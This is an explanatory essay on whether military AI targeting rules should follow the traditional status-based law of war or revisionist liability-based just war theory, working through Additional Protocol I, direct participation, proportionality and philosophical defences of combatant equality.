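# Combatant Status or Individual Liability: Which Theory of Just War Should Limit Military AI?

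## What are the two theories, and why does a military AI need a rule about whom to spare?

Just war theory is the branch of moral philosophy about when people may go to war and what they may do while fighting. Every culture has some version of it, as Lazar (2017) notes in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*. It stands between realism, which in this debate means denying that morality applies in war, and pacifism, which holds that nothing could justify war's horrors.

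Since the 1990s, philosophers of war have disagreed over whom a soldier may kill. One camp holds that soldiers on opposing sides may kill each other because they are soldiers. The other holds that a soldier may kill only people who have personally lost their protection, which usually depends on whose cause is just. Armed forces now use software that finds targets, ranks them and in some cases strikes them. Its designers need an answer they can build into it, and the two camps give them different ones.

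### Two views of who may kill whom

The ethics of war has two parts, *jus ad bellum* and *jus in bello*. The first covers when it is right or lawful to go to war and, as Lazar adds in *Just War Theory*, whether a state may continue a war it has begun. The second covers how to fight, whoever started the war. International humanitarian law (IHL), the legal side of *jus in bello*, consists of the treaties and customs that govern conduct in war. The philosopher Michael Walzer, quoted in The Past's *War Classics*, wrote that war "is always judged twice", once for a state's reasons and once for its methods. Walzer thought the two judgements "logically independent", a phrase that McMahan (2004) takes up in *The Ethics of Killing in War*. For example, invaders can follow every rule about prisoners and civilians while the country resisting them shoots its prisoners.

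The best-known modern statement of the traditional view is Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). On this view, combatants are members of a party's armed forces, and they may attack enemy combatants whatever either side is fighting for. Philosophers call this the moral equality of combatants. Civilians are not legitimate targets, although an attack on a military objective is permitted even if it will foreseeably kill some of them, provided the harm is not excessive. Anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture or incapacity, is also protected. Judith Lichtenberg's *How to judge soldiers whose cause is unjust* splits the doctrine into an "independence thesis" (the rules of fighting do not depend on the rules of resort) and a "symmetry thesis" (soldiers with an unjust cause have the same rights to fight and kill as soldiers with a just one). A targeting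 rule based on this view is a status rule, meaning that it depends on a person's legal category.

Jeff McMahan is the leading revisionist. McMahan calls soldiers who fight in a just war "just combatants" and soldiers whose side lacks a just cause "unjust combatants". *The Traditional Theory of the Just War*, the opening section of McMahan's paper, defines a just cause as an aim that can help to justify war and that a state may permissibly pursue by war. Revisionists hold that a soldier may kill only people who are liable. People become liable by being responsible for a wrongful threat, which means they lose the moral right not to be killed and are not wronged if they are killed. McMahan accepts that this view has unorthodox implications. With few exceptions, unjust combatants act impermissibly even when they attack only enemy combatants. Just combatants may in certain circumstances target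 noncombatants who bear a significant degree of responsibility for the wrong that gave their side its just cause. McMahan greatly narrows this permission in a summary of the later book *Killing in War*, writing that the theory very rarely permits deliberate attacks on civilians. A targeting rule based on this view is a liability rule, under which the permission to attack a person depends on whether that person is individually liable.

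Few revisionists want to rewrite the treaties. According to *Just War Theory*, most agree with traditionalists that states would never accept stricter laws of war and that trying to change the law would undermine its authority. Lazar compares this to a society so violent that the only workable law permits every assault short of murder. A sensible person there might vote to keep the law and still think it wrong to assault anybody. When the law permits an attack that morality forbids, a human soldier's restraint depends on conscience, while a machine's depends partly on its design. A developer can build a system that holds back from attacks the law permits, without waiting for a treaty to change. The developer could even choose a combined rule that permits an attack only if both the status rule and the liability rule permit it.

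### Three kinds of system

Military AI has many uses, including logistics, surveillance and cyber operations, according to *Frequently asked questions* from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to promote and strengthen international humanitarian law (IHL). Three kinds of system directly affect who dies, and restraint takes a different form in each.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses a very similar definition, which Lundgren and Wood (2026) quote in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They think it is too broad for most purposes, because it covers landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades and does not require any artificial intelligence. According to ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), sensors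 measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or electromagnetic signals, and the weapon applies force when the readings fit a generalized "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. Armed forces typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with a human supervisor who can step in.

Restraint in an autonomous weapon means not firing. Except when a supervisor can stop an attack, people have to decide beforehand what the weapon should spare, because whoever activates it cannot know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when. A United Nations discussion in September 2026 helps show where the weapon's own rule matters. After three years of work, government experts adopted a description of lethal autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September, as their chair reported at a preparatory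 meeting for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In an earlier session, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair distinguished a particular formation identified by the people planning an attack from a category of targets within which the system itself determines what to engage. People have already chosen the targets when they specify a formation, but when they specify only a category, the system's rule determines which soldiers it attacks.

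A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or plans for a human to approve. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), for example, reports that AI helped US forces find and choose targets, and that the Washington Post credited it with part of the speed at which they struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. For such a system, restraint means leaving a person off the list of recommended targets or marking the person as protected, though an officer can still order the attack.

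The software's rule matters even if a human must approve each target. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions. An officer with little time per target will mostly consider what is on the software's list. We also cannot assume that the list is good. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence for advocates' claims that Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. A rise in civilian deaths after the military adopted AI does not prove that AI caused it. But targeting can be called accurate only once someone has decided who counts as a correct target, and the two theories disagree about who does.

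The remaining kind is the language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that responds to ordinary-language requests. A staff officer might use one to summarize intelligence reports, compare two plans or draft a fire order. This is decision support in a loose sense, but a targeting program has a fixed job, while a language model receives requests of many kinds. Restraint therefore means refusing a request or carrying out only part of it. A model can apply a rule about whom to spare only if it can detect that a request puts someone's life at stake, which is harder when the connection is indirect. For example, a request for the fuel needed to fly from an airfield to a set of coordinates and back does not mention a person, but it may be a step in killing someone.

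### A targeting specification

All three kinds of system can share one abstract description. A targeting specification is a function from what the system knows about a person and a situation to one of two outputs:

*f*(*k*) = "may attack" or "must not attack"

Here *k* stands for all the information available to the system: the person's clothing, weapons, movements and location, the time, which army the person serves in, and perhaps how the war began. "Must not attack" means that a weapon does not fire, a decision-support system does not recommend an attack, and a language model refuses to assist with one.

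The function's input is the information the system has, which may be false. If sensor data leads the system to misclassify a shepherd's staff as a rifle, it can apply a faultless rule and still kill the wrong person. The output "may attack" permits an attack but does not order one. A commander can have other reasons to hold fire, and the likely harm to bystanders needs a separate assessment. The function must also return an output for every input, including a blurred figure at dusk, so its specification includes a policy for doubt even if its writers never considered one. Any system that picks out some people and passes over others already implements such a function, so the choice is whether to use one that people have examined.

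The closest equivalent to a specification in real weapons is what the ICRC calls a target profile, a pattern of sensor readings that triggers an attack when matched. A target profile is cruder because a specification, as the term is used here, can draw on facts that no sensor measures directly, such as whether a man has given up.

This formulation makes the disagreement between the theories fairly exact. If we change only the entry in an input *k* that records which side has a just cause, the output of a pure status rule never changes, but the output of a liability rule sometimes does. The rules may also use different facts about the person, since being a member of an army is not the same as being responsible for a wrongful threat.

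States could also decide that neither theory should apply to some machines. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people. For those weapons, *f* would return "must not attack" for every human being, soldier or civilian. No such ban is in force. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons at a UN conference that closed on 21 November 2026. Experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The ICRC's proposed ban would not cover decision-support systems or language models, so the choice between the two theories would remain for them.

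Once a rule is chosen, someone also has to write it precisely enough to cover the cases that will come up, get a system to follow it, and check that it does. For modern AI, the second task usually means training on examples. These tasks can fail separately. For example, a specification may correctly protect soldiers who surrender, but if nearly all the surrendering soldiers in the training images carry white flags, the system may learn to spare only soldiers with white flags. If the test images come from the same collection, the system will pass the test, and it may then fire on a man with empty raised hands.

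### The war between A and B

An invented war makes it possible to compare the two theories case by case. Country A invades Country B. A has no just cause, and B, which is defending itself, has one. A's government tells its people the opposite, and most of A's soldiers believe it. Both armies field autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and language models. Each country also has people in the following four positions:

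- A uniformed sentry stands outside an ammunition depot with a loaded rifle, awake and ready to shoot an intruder.
- A conscript cook runs a field kitchen some kilometres behind the front. The cook wears the same uniform as the sentry, joined under threat of prison and has never fired at anyone.
- A civilian weapons engineer designs guidance units for the missiles that the army is firing. The engineer works for a private company, wears no uniform and took the job out of conviction.
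- A surrendering soldier was firing a machine gun a minute ago, has now let go of it, and is walking forward with both hands up.

With two countries, that makes eight people, and a targeting specification has to return an answer for each. The cook and the sentry share a legal category but have little else in common. The engineer belongs to no army but probably adds more to the army's killing power than the cook does. The surrendering soldier is difficult because only the last few seconds differ, while the uniform and the record of the past hour remain the same. The ICRC singles out such rapid changes in a person's status and protection as a reason why attacks on people are especially hard for autonomous weapons to carry out lawfully.

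Suppose B's sensors detect the field kitchen where A's cook is working. To spare the cook, a drone overhead must hold its fire, the targeting software must leave the kitchen off the list it sends to the artillery, and a language model must refuse an officer's request to draft a fire order. If the specification returns "may attack", the drone can fire without a human decision, while the listed target and the drafted order still need one.

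## Whom does the law of war allow a force to kill?

Under the law of war, A and B may each use drones to fire on the other side's cook. The main written source for this rule is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. According to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. Several of its targeting rules also count as customary law, which binds even states outside the treaty.

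The treaty's title is *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The states declare in the preamble that nothing in the treaty legitimizes aggression, so A's invasion remains illegal. They also agree to apply the treaty in full to everyone it protects, no matter how the war began or what cause either side claims. The targeting rules that follow apply to "the Parties to the conflict" without distinguishing the invader from the country under attack.

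### Soldiers

Under the basic rule in Article 48, which lawyers call distinction, the parties must always distinguish civilians from combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 43 defines a party's armed forces as all the organized forces, groups and units under a command that answers to that party for its subordinates' conduct. Every member is a combatant except medical personnel and chaplains. Combatants have a right to fight, so an enemy who captures them cannot prosecute them for lawful acts of war. Everyone outside the armed forces is a civilian except, in rare cases, inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader.

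A soldier's job makes no difference to whether an enemy may lawfully attack them. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance*, a 2009 study by its legal adviser Nils Melzer, treats members of regular forces as non-civilians whatever their conduct or function, and gives cooks as an example of combatants whose work need not involve fighting. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) reaches the same result, reasoning that membership makes a person "liable" to attack because the organization's hostile intent can be imputed to the individual. "Liable" here means only that an enemy may lawfully attack. A conscript cook who joined under threat of prison may have no hostile intent, but the law puts the cook in the same category as a sentry.

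The category also covers soldiers who pose no threat at the moment. According to an older ICRC commentary on the treaty, quoted in the 2009 study, an enemy may attack members of armed forces at any time. Soldiers asleep in barracks are therefore lawful targets, as are retreating soldiers, who may fight again. Membership ends only when a soldier leaves active duty and returns to civilian life, through discharge or as a deactivated reservist, so a sergeant at home for the weekend is presumably still a member.

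The main exception is Article 41, which protects anyone *hors de combat*. This covers people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They keep this protection only while they refrain from hostile acts and do not try to escape. Article 42 adds aircrew who parachute from a stricken aircraft, but not paratroopers. The machine-gunner who surrenders therefore becomes protected within seconds, even though he was firing a minute earlier.

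The protection extends to people whom an attacker *should* recognize as *hors de combat*, which depends on what the attacker can find out. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, links this to a principle from a war crimes trial after the Second World War: the law judges those who plan or carry out an attack by the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a wounded man screaming, but a pilot strafing the same trench cannot, so the man may be a lawful target for the pilot but not for the infantryman. Wood thinks machines can recognize surrender more easily than critics suppose, because the law requires only a clear outward sign, and some autonomous systems can already recognize raised hands and discarded weapons.

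### Civilians who take part in the fighting

Under Article 51(3), civilians are protected "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Here the law turns from what people are to what they do. The treaty does not define direct participation, so the ICRC proposed three tests, all of which an act must meet:

- **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
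- **Direct causation.** The act brings about the harm in one causal step, or is an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The act is specifically designed to help one party by harming another.

The requirement of direct causation protects A's weapons engineer. Designing and producing weapons builds up an army's capacity to do harm, but someone else then does the harm. The engineer is protected even if the army could not fight without the engineer's work. By contrast, one of several lookouts in an ambush takes a direct part in hostilities even if the ambush would have succeeded anyway. Most of the experts the ICRC consulted regarded civilian weapons scientists as protected, although some had doubts about extreme cases such as the nuclear scientists of the Second World War. Supplying food to an army also contributes to harm only indirectly, so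 a civilian caterer who cooked the same meals as A's conscript would be protected from direct attack, though still at risk from an attack on soldiers nearby.

A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection only for the duration of the act, including preparing for it and travelling to and from it. Protection then returns, and it lapses again if the civilian rejoins the fighting. Lawyers call this the "revolving door". The ICRC defends it, arguing that past participation is a poor guide to what a civilian will do next, so a longer loss of protection would lead to mistaken attacks.

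Software has produced a hard case for these tests. Saito, Godsoe and Tan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, compare three civilian hackers. The first uses a language model to help write an attack script, then launches it by hand. The second runs an AI agent that proposes each step of a break-in and waits for approval. Both cause the harm directly. The third tells a team of agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a military logistics company, starts them and walks away. Over the next hours or days, the agents choose the weaknesses, write the attack code and decide when to run it.

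The direct-causation test seems to miss the hacker, because many machine decisions separate the launch from the harm, leaving no single causal step. The hacker also differs from a member of a drone crew, who performs a known part in a strike on a known target. The hacker acts alone, and only the operation's goal is settled at launch. Saito and colleagues conclude that the test puts the hacker in the same category as weapons researchers, even though the hacker has deliberately sent something harmful at a military target. The time limit fails as well, because after the launch there is no human activity whose end would restore protection.

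A mine also kills long after someone lays it, yet the ICRC counts mine-laying as direct. Saito and colleagues answer that a mine carries out a decision its user built in, while the agents make new ones. They propose a five-level scale for how much the human fixed in advance, from a complete attack plan (level one) to a bare objective (level five). They put the third hacker at level five, where they think the test no longer works. But this hacker named one company to attack, which looks closer to level four, where they think lawyers can still apply the test with some argument. The case may therefore depart less from existing law than the paper suggests.

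It is harder to say how long participation lasts. Suppose a civilian in A starts such a system against B's fuel depots and goes to bed. If only the launch counts as participation, B may attack the civilian for a few minutes, but if the whole run counts, B may do so for days, even while the civilian sleeps. The ICRC's guidance presumes protection when it is doubtful whether conduct amounts to direct participation, so a cautious status rule would protect the sleeping civilian.

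### Armed groups without uniforms

A and B both have regular armies with enlistment records and uniforms, but rebel groups often have neither. The ICRC treats people as members of an armed group when they have a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves direct participation in hostilities. They lose protection from attack for as long as they have that role, which can begin before a trained recruit's first battle. This rule is meant to prevent rebels from regaining civilian protection between attacks while government soldiers can be attacked at any time. Recruiters, trainers, financiers, propagandists and weapons smugglers usually remain civilians.

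The United States counts more people as members of an armed group than the ICRC does. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) compares the two approaches, and *A Living Document* (Maddocks, 2024), an essay on Just Security, explains how they differ. Under the US manual, signs of membership include performing tasks like those of combat support or combat service support in a state's army. Membership is itself a ground for attack, separate from direct participation in hostilities. A rebel cook would normally be a civilian under the ICRC's approach but probably a member under the US one. Since a government's military cooks are also lawful targets, the US test removes an imbalance between the two sides, but it does so by exposing more people to attack.

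Anyone writing a status rule for a war against an armed group has to choose a test of membership. The ICRC's test depends on what a person does for the group, so it is closer to an individual assessment than anything the law applies to regular soldiers. It still does not depend on whether the group's cause is just or whether the person joined freely.

### Doubt and bystanders

Under Article 50(1), a force must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about the person's status. The United States long resisted this presumption. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, earlier versions of the US manual warned that fighters would exploit it and that defenders would have less reason to keep civilians away from military targets. The Pentagon changed its position in 2023. Its announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, describes a legal duty to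 presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

Neither version specifies how strong the information must be. The ICRC asks for as much certainty as is reasonably achievable, given the intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do to the attacking force or to protected people, and it rejects the standard of a criminal trial. The treaty also contains no matching presumption for cases where it is unclear whether a known soldier is surrendering, and Article 41 requires the soldier to express the intention to surrender clearly.

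An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Soldiers' deaths do not count as harm, and the ICRC also leaves out civilians who are directly participating in hostilities. If a farmer is delivering potatoes to A's field kitchen, B must weigh the farmer's life against the advantage of killing a cook, which is probably small. A would have to make the same comparison before striking B's kitchen, because military advantage counts in the same way for both sides.

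Article 57 also requires precautions. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian losses would be excessive. They must give civilians effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

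### May a force kill a soldier it could capture?

Suppose B's soldiers find A's cook alone and unarmed in a cellar, with every exit covered. The cook has not surrendered. One dispute is whether the cook is already in B's power and so *hors de combat*. According to the ICRC's older commentary, a defenceless enemy is protected even without laying down arms. Wood disagrees, because an unarmed person can still kill and can choose to keep fighting against hopeless odds.

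In a wider dispute about necessity, the ICRC argues that even against a lawful target, a force may use no more violence than it needs for a legitimate military purpose. It cites the jurist Jean Pictet, who held that soldiers should, if they can, capture an enemy rather than wound him, and wound him rather than kill him. The ICRC's experts disagreed more sharply about this part of the guidance than about any other. Some held that a force may kill only when it cannot capture, while others insisted that the law of war contains no duty to capture.

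The two groups' positions were closer than they sound. No expert claimed that soldiers must take extra risks to save an enemy, or that they may kill when there is manifestly no military need. The ICRC also concedes that its principle would rarely change anything on a large battlefield. The principle matters more where a force controls the area. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian in a restaurant is phoning target information to an attacking air force from a district that the defending side firmly holds. The civilian is directly participating in hostilities, but the defending soldiers may be able to arrest the civilian without additional danger.

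Israel's High Court took a similar position in 2006, holding that a force may not attack a civilian who is directly participating if a less harmful means is available. It accepted that arrest is sometimes impossible or too dangerous. The ruling was about civilians, so it does not settle the case of the cook. The ICRC's position would add to the status rule a requirement to consider whether a less harmful means is available, which its opponents reject.

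### Must the weapon itself tell soldiers from civilians?

Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that using them is unlawful because machines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Wood replies that the principle of distinction governs how people direct attacks. Rifles and bombs cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and the law has never required them to.

Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. Between five and ten civilians work inside, and a few dozen more work in the office building next door. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the command centre and pose a small risk to the people next door. An armed drone would enter and shoot people whom its software identifies as soldiers. It would also kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.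 Wood concludes that the drone is lawful if the bomb is. Since the attacker must minimize civilian deaths, the law may even require using the drone.

The obvious objection is that the two sets of deaths differ in kind, because the bomb kills the cleaner as a side effect of destroying the building, whereas the drone picks out the cleaner and shoots. Wood answers that nobody in the example attacks a civilian. The commander directs either weapon at the command centre and expects some civilian deaths. The drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense, since it only executes a process that the commander started.

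The strength of Wood's reply depends on what counts as the target. The reply is persuasive if the target is the building. But if each person the drone singles out is a separate target, the commander launches it knowing that some targets will be civilians, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify. The reply is also strongest where a bomb would have been lawful anyway. A drone that roams a district looking for soldiers has no building as its target, and its mistakes are harder to describe as side effects. Wood accepts that a weapon without limits in time and space could gravely endanger large areas.

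If Wood is right, a weapon can be lawful even if it cannot apply the whole status rule by itself. The people who launch it must comply with the rule, and they can do so partly by choosing when and where to use it. An anti-tank weapon that cannot distinguish a tank from a bulldozer may be lawful to use in an empty desert but unlawful to use beside a building site.

### The status rule as a list of questions

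For a war between two states such as A and B, the rule can be reduced to seven questions. The first five determine what the specification returns for a particular person, and the last two apply to the attack as a whole. None of the answers depends on who started the war.

1. Is the person in the attacker's power, clearly surrendering, incapacitated by wounds or sickness, or parachuting from an aircraft in distress, or should the attacker recognize this in the circumstances? If yes, and the person is neither committing a hostile act nor trying to escape, the answer is "must not attack". Otherwise, go to question 2.
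2. Is the person a medic or chaplain who is keeping to that role? If yes, "must not attack". If no, go to question 3.
3. Does the available information show that the person belongs to the enemy's armed forces? If yes, go to question 5. If no, or if there is doubt, go to question 4.
4. Is the person taking a direct part in hostilities now, on all three of the ICRC's tests? If yes, go to question 5. If no, or if there is doubt, "must not attack".
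5. Could the attacker plainly capture the person without extra risk, so that killing serves no military need? On the ICRC's view, a yes means "must not attack". Lawyers who reject a duty to capture skip this question.
6. Have those planning the attack taken all feasible precautions to verify the target and spare civilians? If no, "must not attack". If yes, go to question 7.
7. Would the expected civilian harm be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage? If yes, "must not attack". If no, "may attack".

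## Why might soldiers on both sides be equally open to attack?

The law lets A's drones kill a cook in B's army who is helping to repel A's invasion. Philosophers who think such killings are also morally permissible have to explain how the cook lost the right not to be killed. Some of their arguments, if sound, would show that A's soldiers do not wrong the cook. Others show at most that the world is better off with a law that treats both sides alike, but such a law can still permit wrongful killings.

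### Walzer's dangerous soldiers

Walzer's main argument, as Lazar reconstructs it, starts from everyone's rights to life and liberty. An act of war is legitimate only if it does not violate the rights of the people it targets, and people can lose those rights only through something they do. Soldiers lose them by fighting, since each has "allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man". Soldiers on both sides are dangerous to each other, so both sides lose their immunity from attack. Civilians keep theirs because they have done nothing comparable.

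On this view, soldiers who pose a threat are open to attack whether or not they are at fault. The Open University's course *The moral equality of combatants* calls this "material non-innocence", meaning that if you threaten me, I may defend myself even if you never chose to threaten me. A conscript at the front is therefore as open to attack as a volunteer. An army cook is a harder case, because cooking threatens nobody. In later work, Walzer argues that belonging to a collective that is actively fighting is enough to make a soldier open to attack.

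The obvious objection is that some threats are justified. McMahan notes in *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* that Walzer himself gives an example, in which a bank robber shoots a guard who is reaching for a gun. The robber is guilty of murder because he had no right to rob the bank and so no right to fight off its defenders. The guard was dangerous to the robber but had not lost any rights. Walzer also concedes that aggression is a crime, so if A's invasion is like the robbery, B's sentry has not lost any rights either.

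Walzer replies that the war is not the soldier's crime. A thief decides to rob, whereas a soldier fights for a political community whose leaders decided to go to war. Barry and Christie explain in *The Moral Equality of Combatants* that the permission Walzer gives soldiers is a privilege, meaning that soldiers who kill each other do no wrong, but neither has to let the other attack unopposed. Similarly, two people who spot the same coin in the street may each pick it up, and neither has to let the other have it.

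Barry and Christie think this separates soldiers from their cause too completely. Walzer sympathizes with General Eisenhower, who refused to meet a captured German general. But Eisenhower blamed the general for taking part in the war, not for breaking its rules. If soldiers had no responsibility for the war, it would also be hard to explain why anyone should desert from an aggressor's army that follows the rules of war. And even if A's soldiers are blameless because their leaders chose the war, as Walzer replies, that does not explain how B's cook lost a right.

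Lazar finds another objection simpler and more telling. Almost every war kills civilians as a side effect, and these deaths are permissible only if the goal is worth them. Suppose A's drone strikes B's field kitchen and also kills a farmer delivering potatoes. The military advantage only brings an unjust conquest closer, so nothing good outweighs the farmer's death. Lazar concludes that full equality is false even if every soldier has lost the right to life.

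### Consent, conscripts and orders

Soldiers might instead be open to attack because they agreed to be. The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that by enlisting voluntarily, soldiers waive their right not to be killed by the enemy. Enemies who kill each other therefore do no wrong, whichever side is just.

McMahan answers that accepting a risk of harm is different from permitting the harm. A person who walks through a dangerous neighbourhood at night accepts a risk of being mugged but does not permit the mugging. McMahan also imagines a Polish man who enlists in 1939 and puts on a uniform to draw German fire away from civilians. The man knows the Germans will treat him as a target but still thinks they have no right to shoot him.

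Benbaji and Statman (2019) reply in *War by Agreement* that the content of a role does not depend on what its holder thinks it is. People who marry are bound by the legal terms of marriage even if they have misunderstood the rules on divorce. A man who thinks his wedding is a Masonic initiation has not consented to marriage, but soldiers know that they are joining an army. This reply deals with ignorance of the details, but it does not show that the role includes a *moral* waiver. The Polish volunteer could accept that German soldiers should not be prosecuted for fighting, which is all the law requires, and still believe that they wrong him.

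Conscripts make the argument harder to defend. Benbaji and Statman compare them to a man who enters a boxing ring only because he desperately needs money to save his child. He still accepts the rules and cannot complain when his opponent hits him, since the opponent has nothing to do with his plight. The comparison works fairly well for A's cook, whom A's own government threatened with prison. It works much worse for a conscript in B, because his country is calling people up in response to A's invasion, so his opponent caused his plight. Yet equality depends on B's conscript waiving his right not to be attacked, since revisionists already allow B to attack most of A's soldiers.

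The philosopher David Estlund makes a related argument about obeying orders. He holds that if a state's institutions properly consider whether a war is just, a soldier would be wrong to follow their own judgment instead. Barry and Christie doubt that any state's procedures are reliable enough, and they add that good procedures cannot absolve a soldier who knows that the order is gravely wrong. Even if Estlund's argument succeeds, it covers only soldiers whose states have the right kind of institutions, and a government that lies to its people about an invasion probably lacks them.

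### The contract between states

The most developed defence of equality treats the laws of war as a contract. Benbaji (2011), in *The Moral Power of Soldiers to Undertake the Duty of Obedience*, sets it out in four premises:

1. Decent states and their citizens can expect more safety, and better protection of their rights, under rules that treat both sides alike than under rules that favour the just side.
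2. These rules neither arise from unfair inequalities of power or welfare nor maintain them.
3. Soldiers accept the rules by taking on the role of soldier.
4. If the first three premises are true, soldiers who accept the role waive their moral right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, even unjustly.

The fourth premise needs the most defence, because it says that a convention can change who wrongs whom. Benbaji and Statman support it with two driving cases. In the first, a driver on an ordinary road can avoid a fatal obstacle only by swerving into the other lane and killing someone coming the other way. Swerving would be the moral equivalent of homicide. In the second, the same swerve happens in a desert with no lanes or traffic rules. It wrongs nobody, because neither driver has a claim to that strip of sand without traffic rules to create one. Not every arrangement can change people's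 claims in this way. Slaves might gain by promising obedience in return for an end to beatings, but the promise would not bind them, because it would be made under unjust conditions.

States can accept a rule that lets an invader's soldiers kill their own because they agree to it in advance, before they know which wars they will face. Benbaji and Statman argue that an army deters attack better if it obeys without first investigating whether the war is just. They also think that the warring parties have to enforce the rules themselves, so each must be able to tell whether the other has broken them. If only the just side were allowed to kill, each side would see every enemy shot as a crime and retaliate. Under the symmetrical rule, a soldier in an unjust war resembles an executioner who carries out a court's mistaken sentence, in that it is the state that violates the victim's right.

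McMahan disputes the first premise. He argues that if soldiers refused to fight without good reason to think their cause just, there would be fewer unjust wars, and fewer soldiers would die in them. He adds that soldiers could see that Germany's invasion of Poland was unjust without careful investigation. Benbaji and Statman doubt that young Germans under Nazi propaganda could see this so easily, and they think governments would produce more propaganda if they had to persuade every soldier. They also expect just wars to become harder to fight. A pilot ordered to make a permissible pre-emptive strike might refuse until someone had removed her doubts, and by then the strike would no longer surprise the enemy.

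They give most weight to a third reply, about bluffing. A state can deter its enemies by threatening a war that the contract forbids, but only if its soldiers would obey. This is a strange basis for the moral equality of soldiers. The rest of the dispute is about what soldiers and governments would do under a rule that no state has tried, and neither side has much evidence.

Contract theorists answer Lazar's point about the farmer by saying that civilians are also parties to the contract, and authorize their state to waive their right not to be killed as a side effect. A reviewer of *War by Agreement* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that Benbaji and Statman count people as accepting a legal system if they habitually follow its rules. People follow rules from habit, self-interest or fear, which seems too little to count as giving up a right to life. The problem is worst under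 authoritarian governments. If acceptance requires fair political relations, citizens of these states have not accepted the contract, and it covers only a few countries. If it is enough that decent people *would* have agreed, then the ruler's signature makes no difference, and it is unclear why the arrangement counts as a contract.

The theory also has some odd results. It implies that invaders who kill Nicaraguan soldiers don't violate the soldiers' rights, but that if they enter Costa Rica, which has no army, and kill civilians who take up arms, they do violate the civilians' rights. Benbaji and Statman accept this because they think organized roles change people's rights everywhere else in social life. *Duels and War* questions more broadly why we should expect the wars allowed under such an agreement to serve justice rather than injustice on the whole.

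The contract applies only to people who can justifiably believe that the institutions they serve are basically decent. In their general account of roles, Benbaji and Statman say that people who know they are about to inflict a serious and unjust harm ought to refuse, even though going ahead would not violate the victim's rights. For soldiers who are sure that their war is unjust, they say only that refusal is "probably desirable."

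### What ignorance can excuse

Most of A's soldiers believe their government's account of the war. Walzer points out that soldiers on both sides usually have similar motives, such as loyalty and trust in their leaders. From their point of view, whether their cause is just is largely a matter of luck. This makes it hard to blame A's soldiers, but being blameless does not make their actions permissible. Someone who shoots a stranger after honestly mistaking him for a murderer has a good excuse, but still wrongs him.

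Barry and Christie think that an attacker's ignorance can affect how much harm others may do to him, as well as excuse him. They discuss *People v. Young*, a 1962 New York case in which Young saw two men struggling with a youth and went to the youth's rescue. The men were plain-clothes detectives making an arrest, and one suffered a broken leg. Young had acted admirably on the evidence he had. A third party who knew the facts could use some force to stop him, but it is not clear that this person could justifiably do more harm to Young than to either detective. Barry and Christie suggest that some soldiers are in Young's position, such as an indoctrinated North Korean who reasonably believes that an attack is self-defence.

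The philosopher Jonathan Quong offers a case for the opposite view. A totalitarian regime completely deceives some young soldiers, who prepare to shell a village they think is a terrorist camp. Only innocent civilians live there, and peacekeepers can save them only by killing the soldiers. Quong argues that if the soldiers were as innocent as the villagers in every relevant way, the peacekeepers would have no grounds to kill them. Barry and Christie answer that the peacekeepers could still act to save the larger number. They also think the case skews intuitions, because any soldier should see that destroying a whole village is disproportionate, and because most people already think it worse to harm civilians. If both groups were soldiers and the mistaken side had admirable motives, it would be much less intuitive that the mistaken soldiers had lost their rights.

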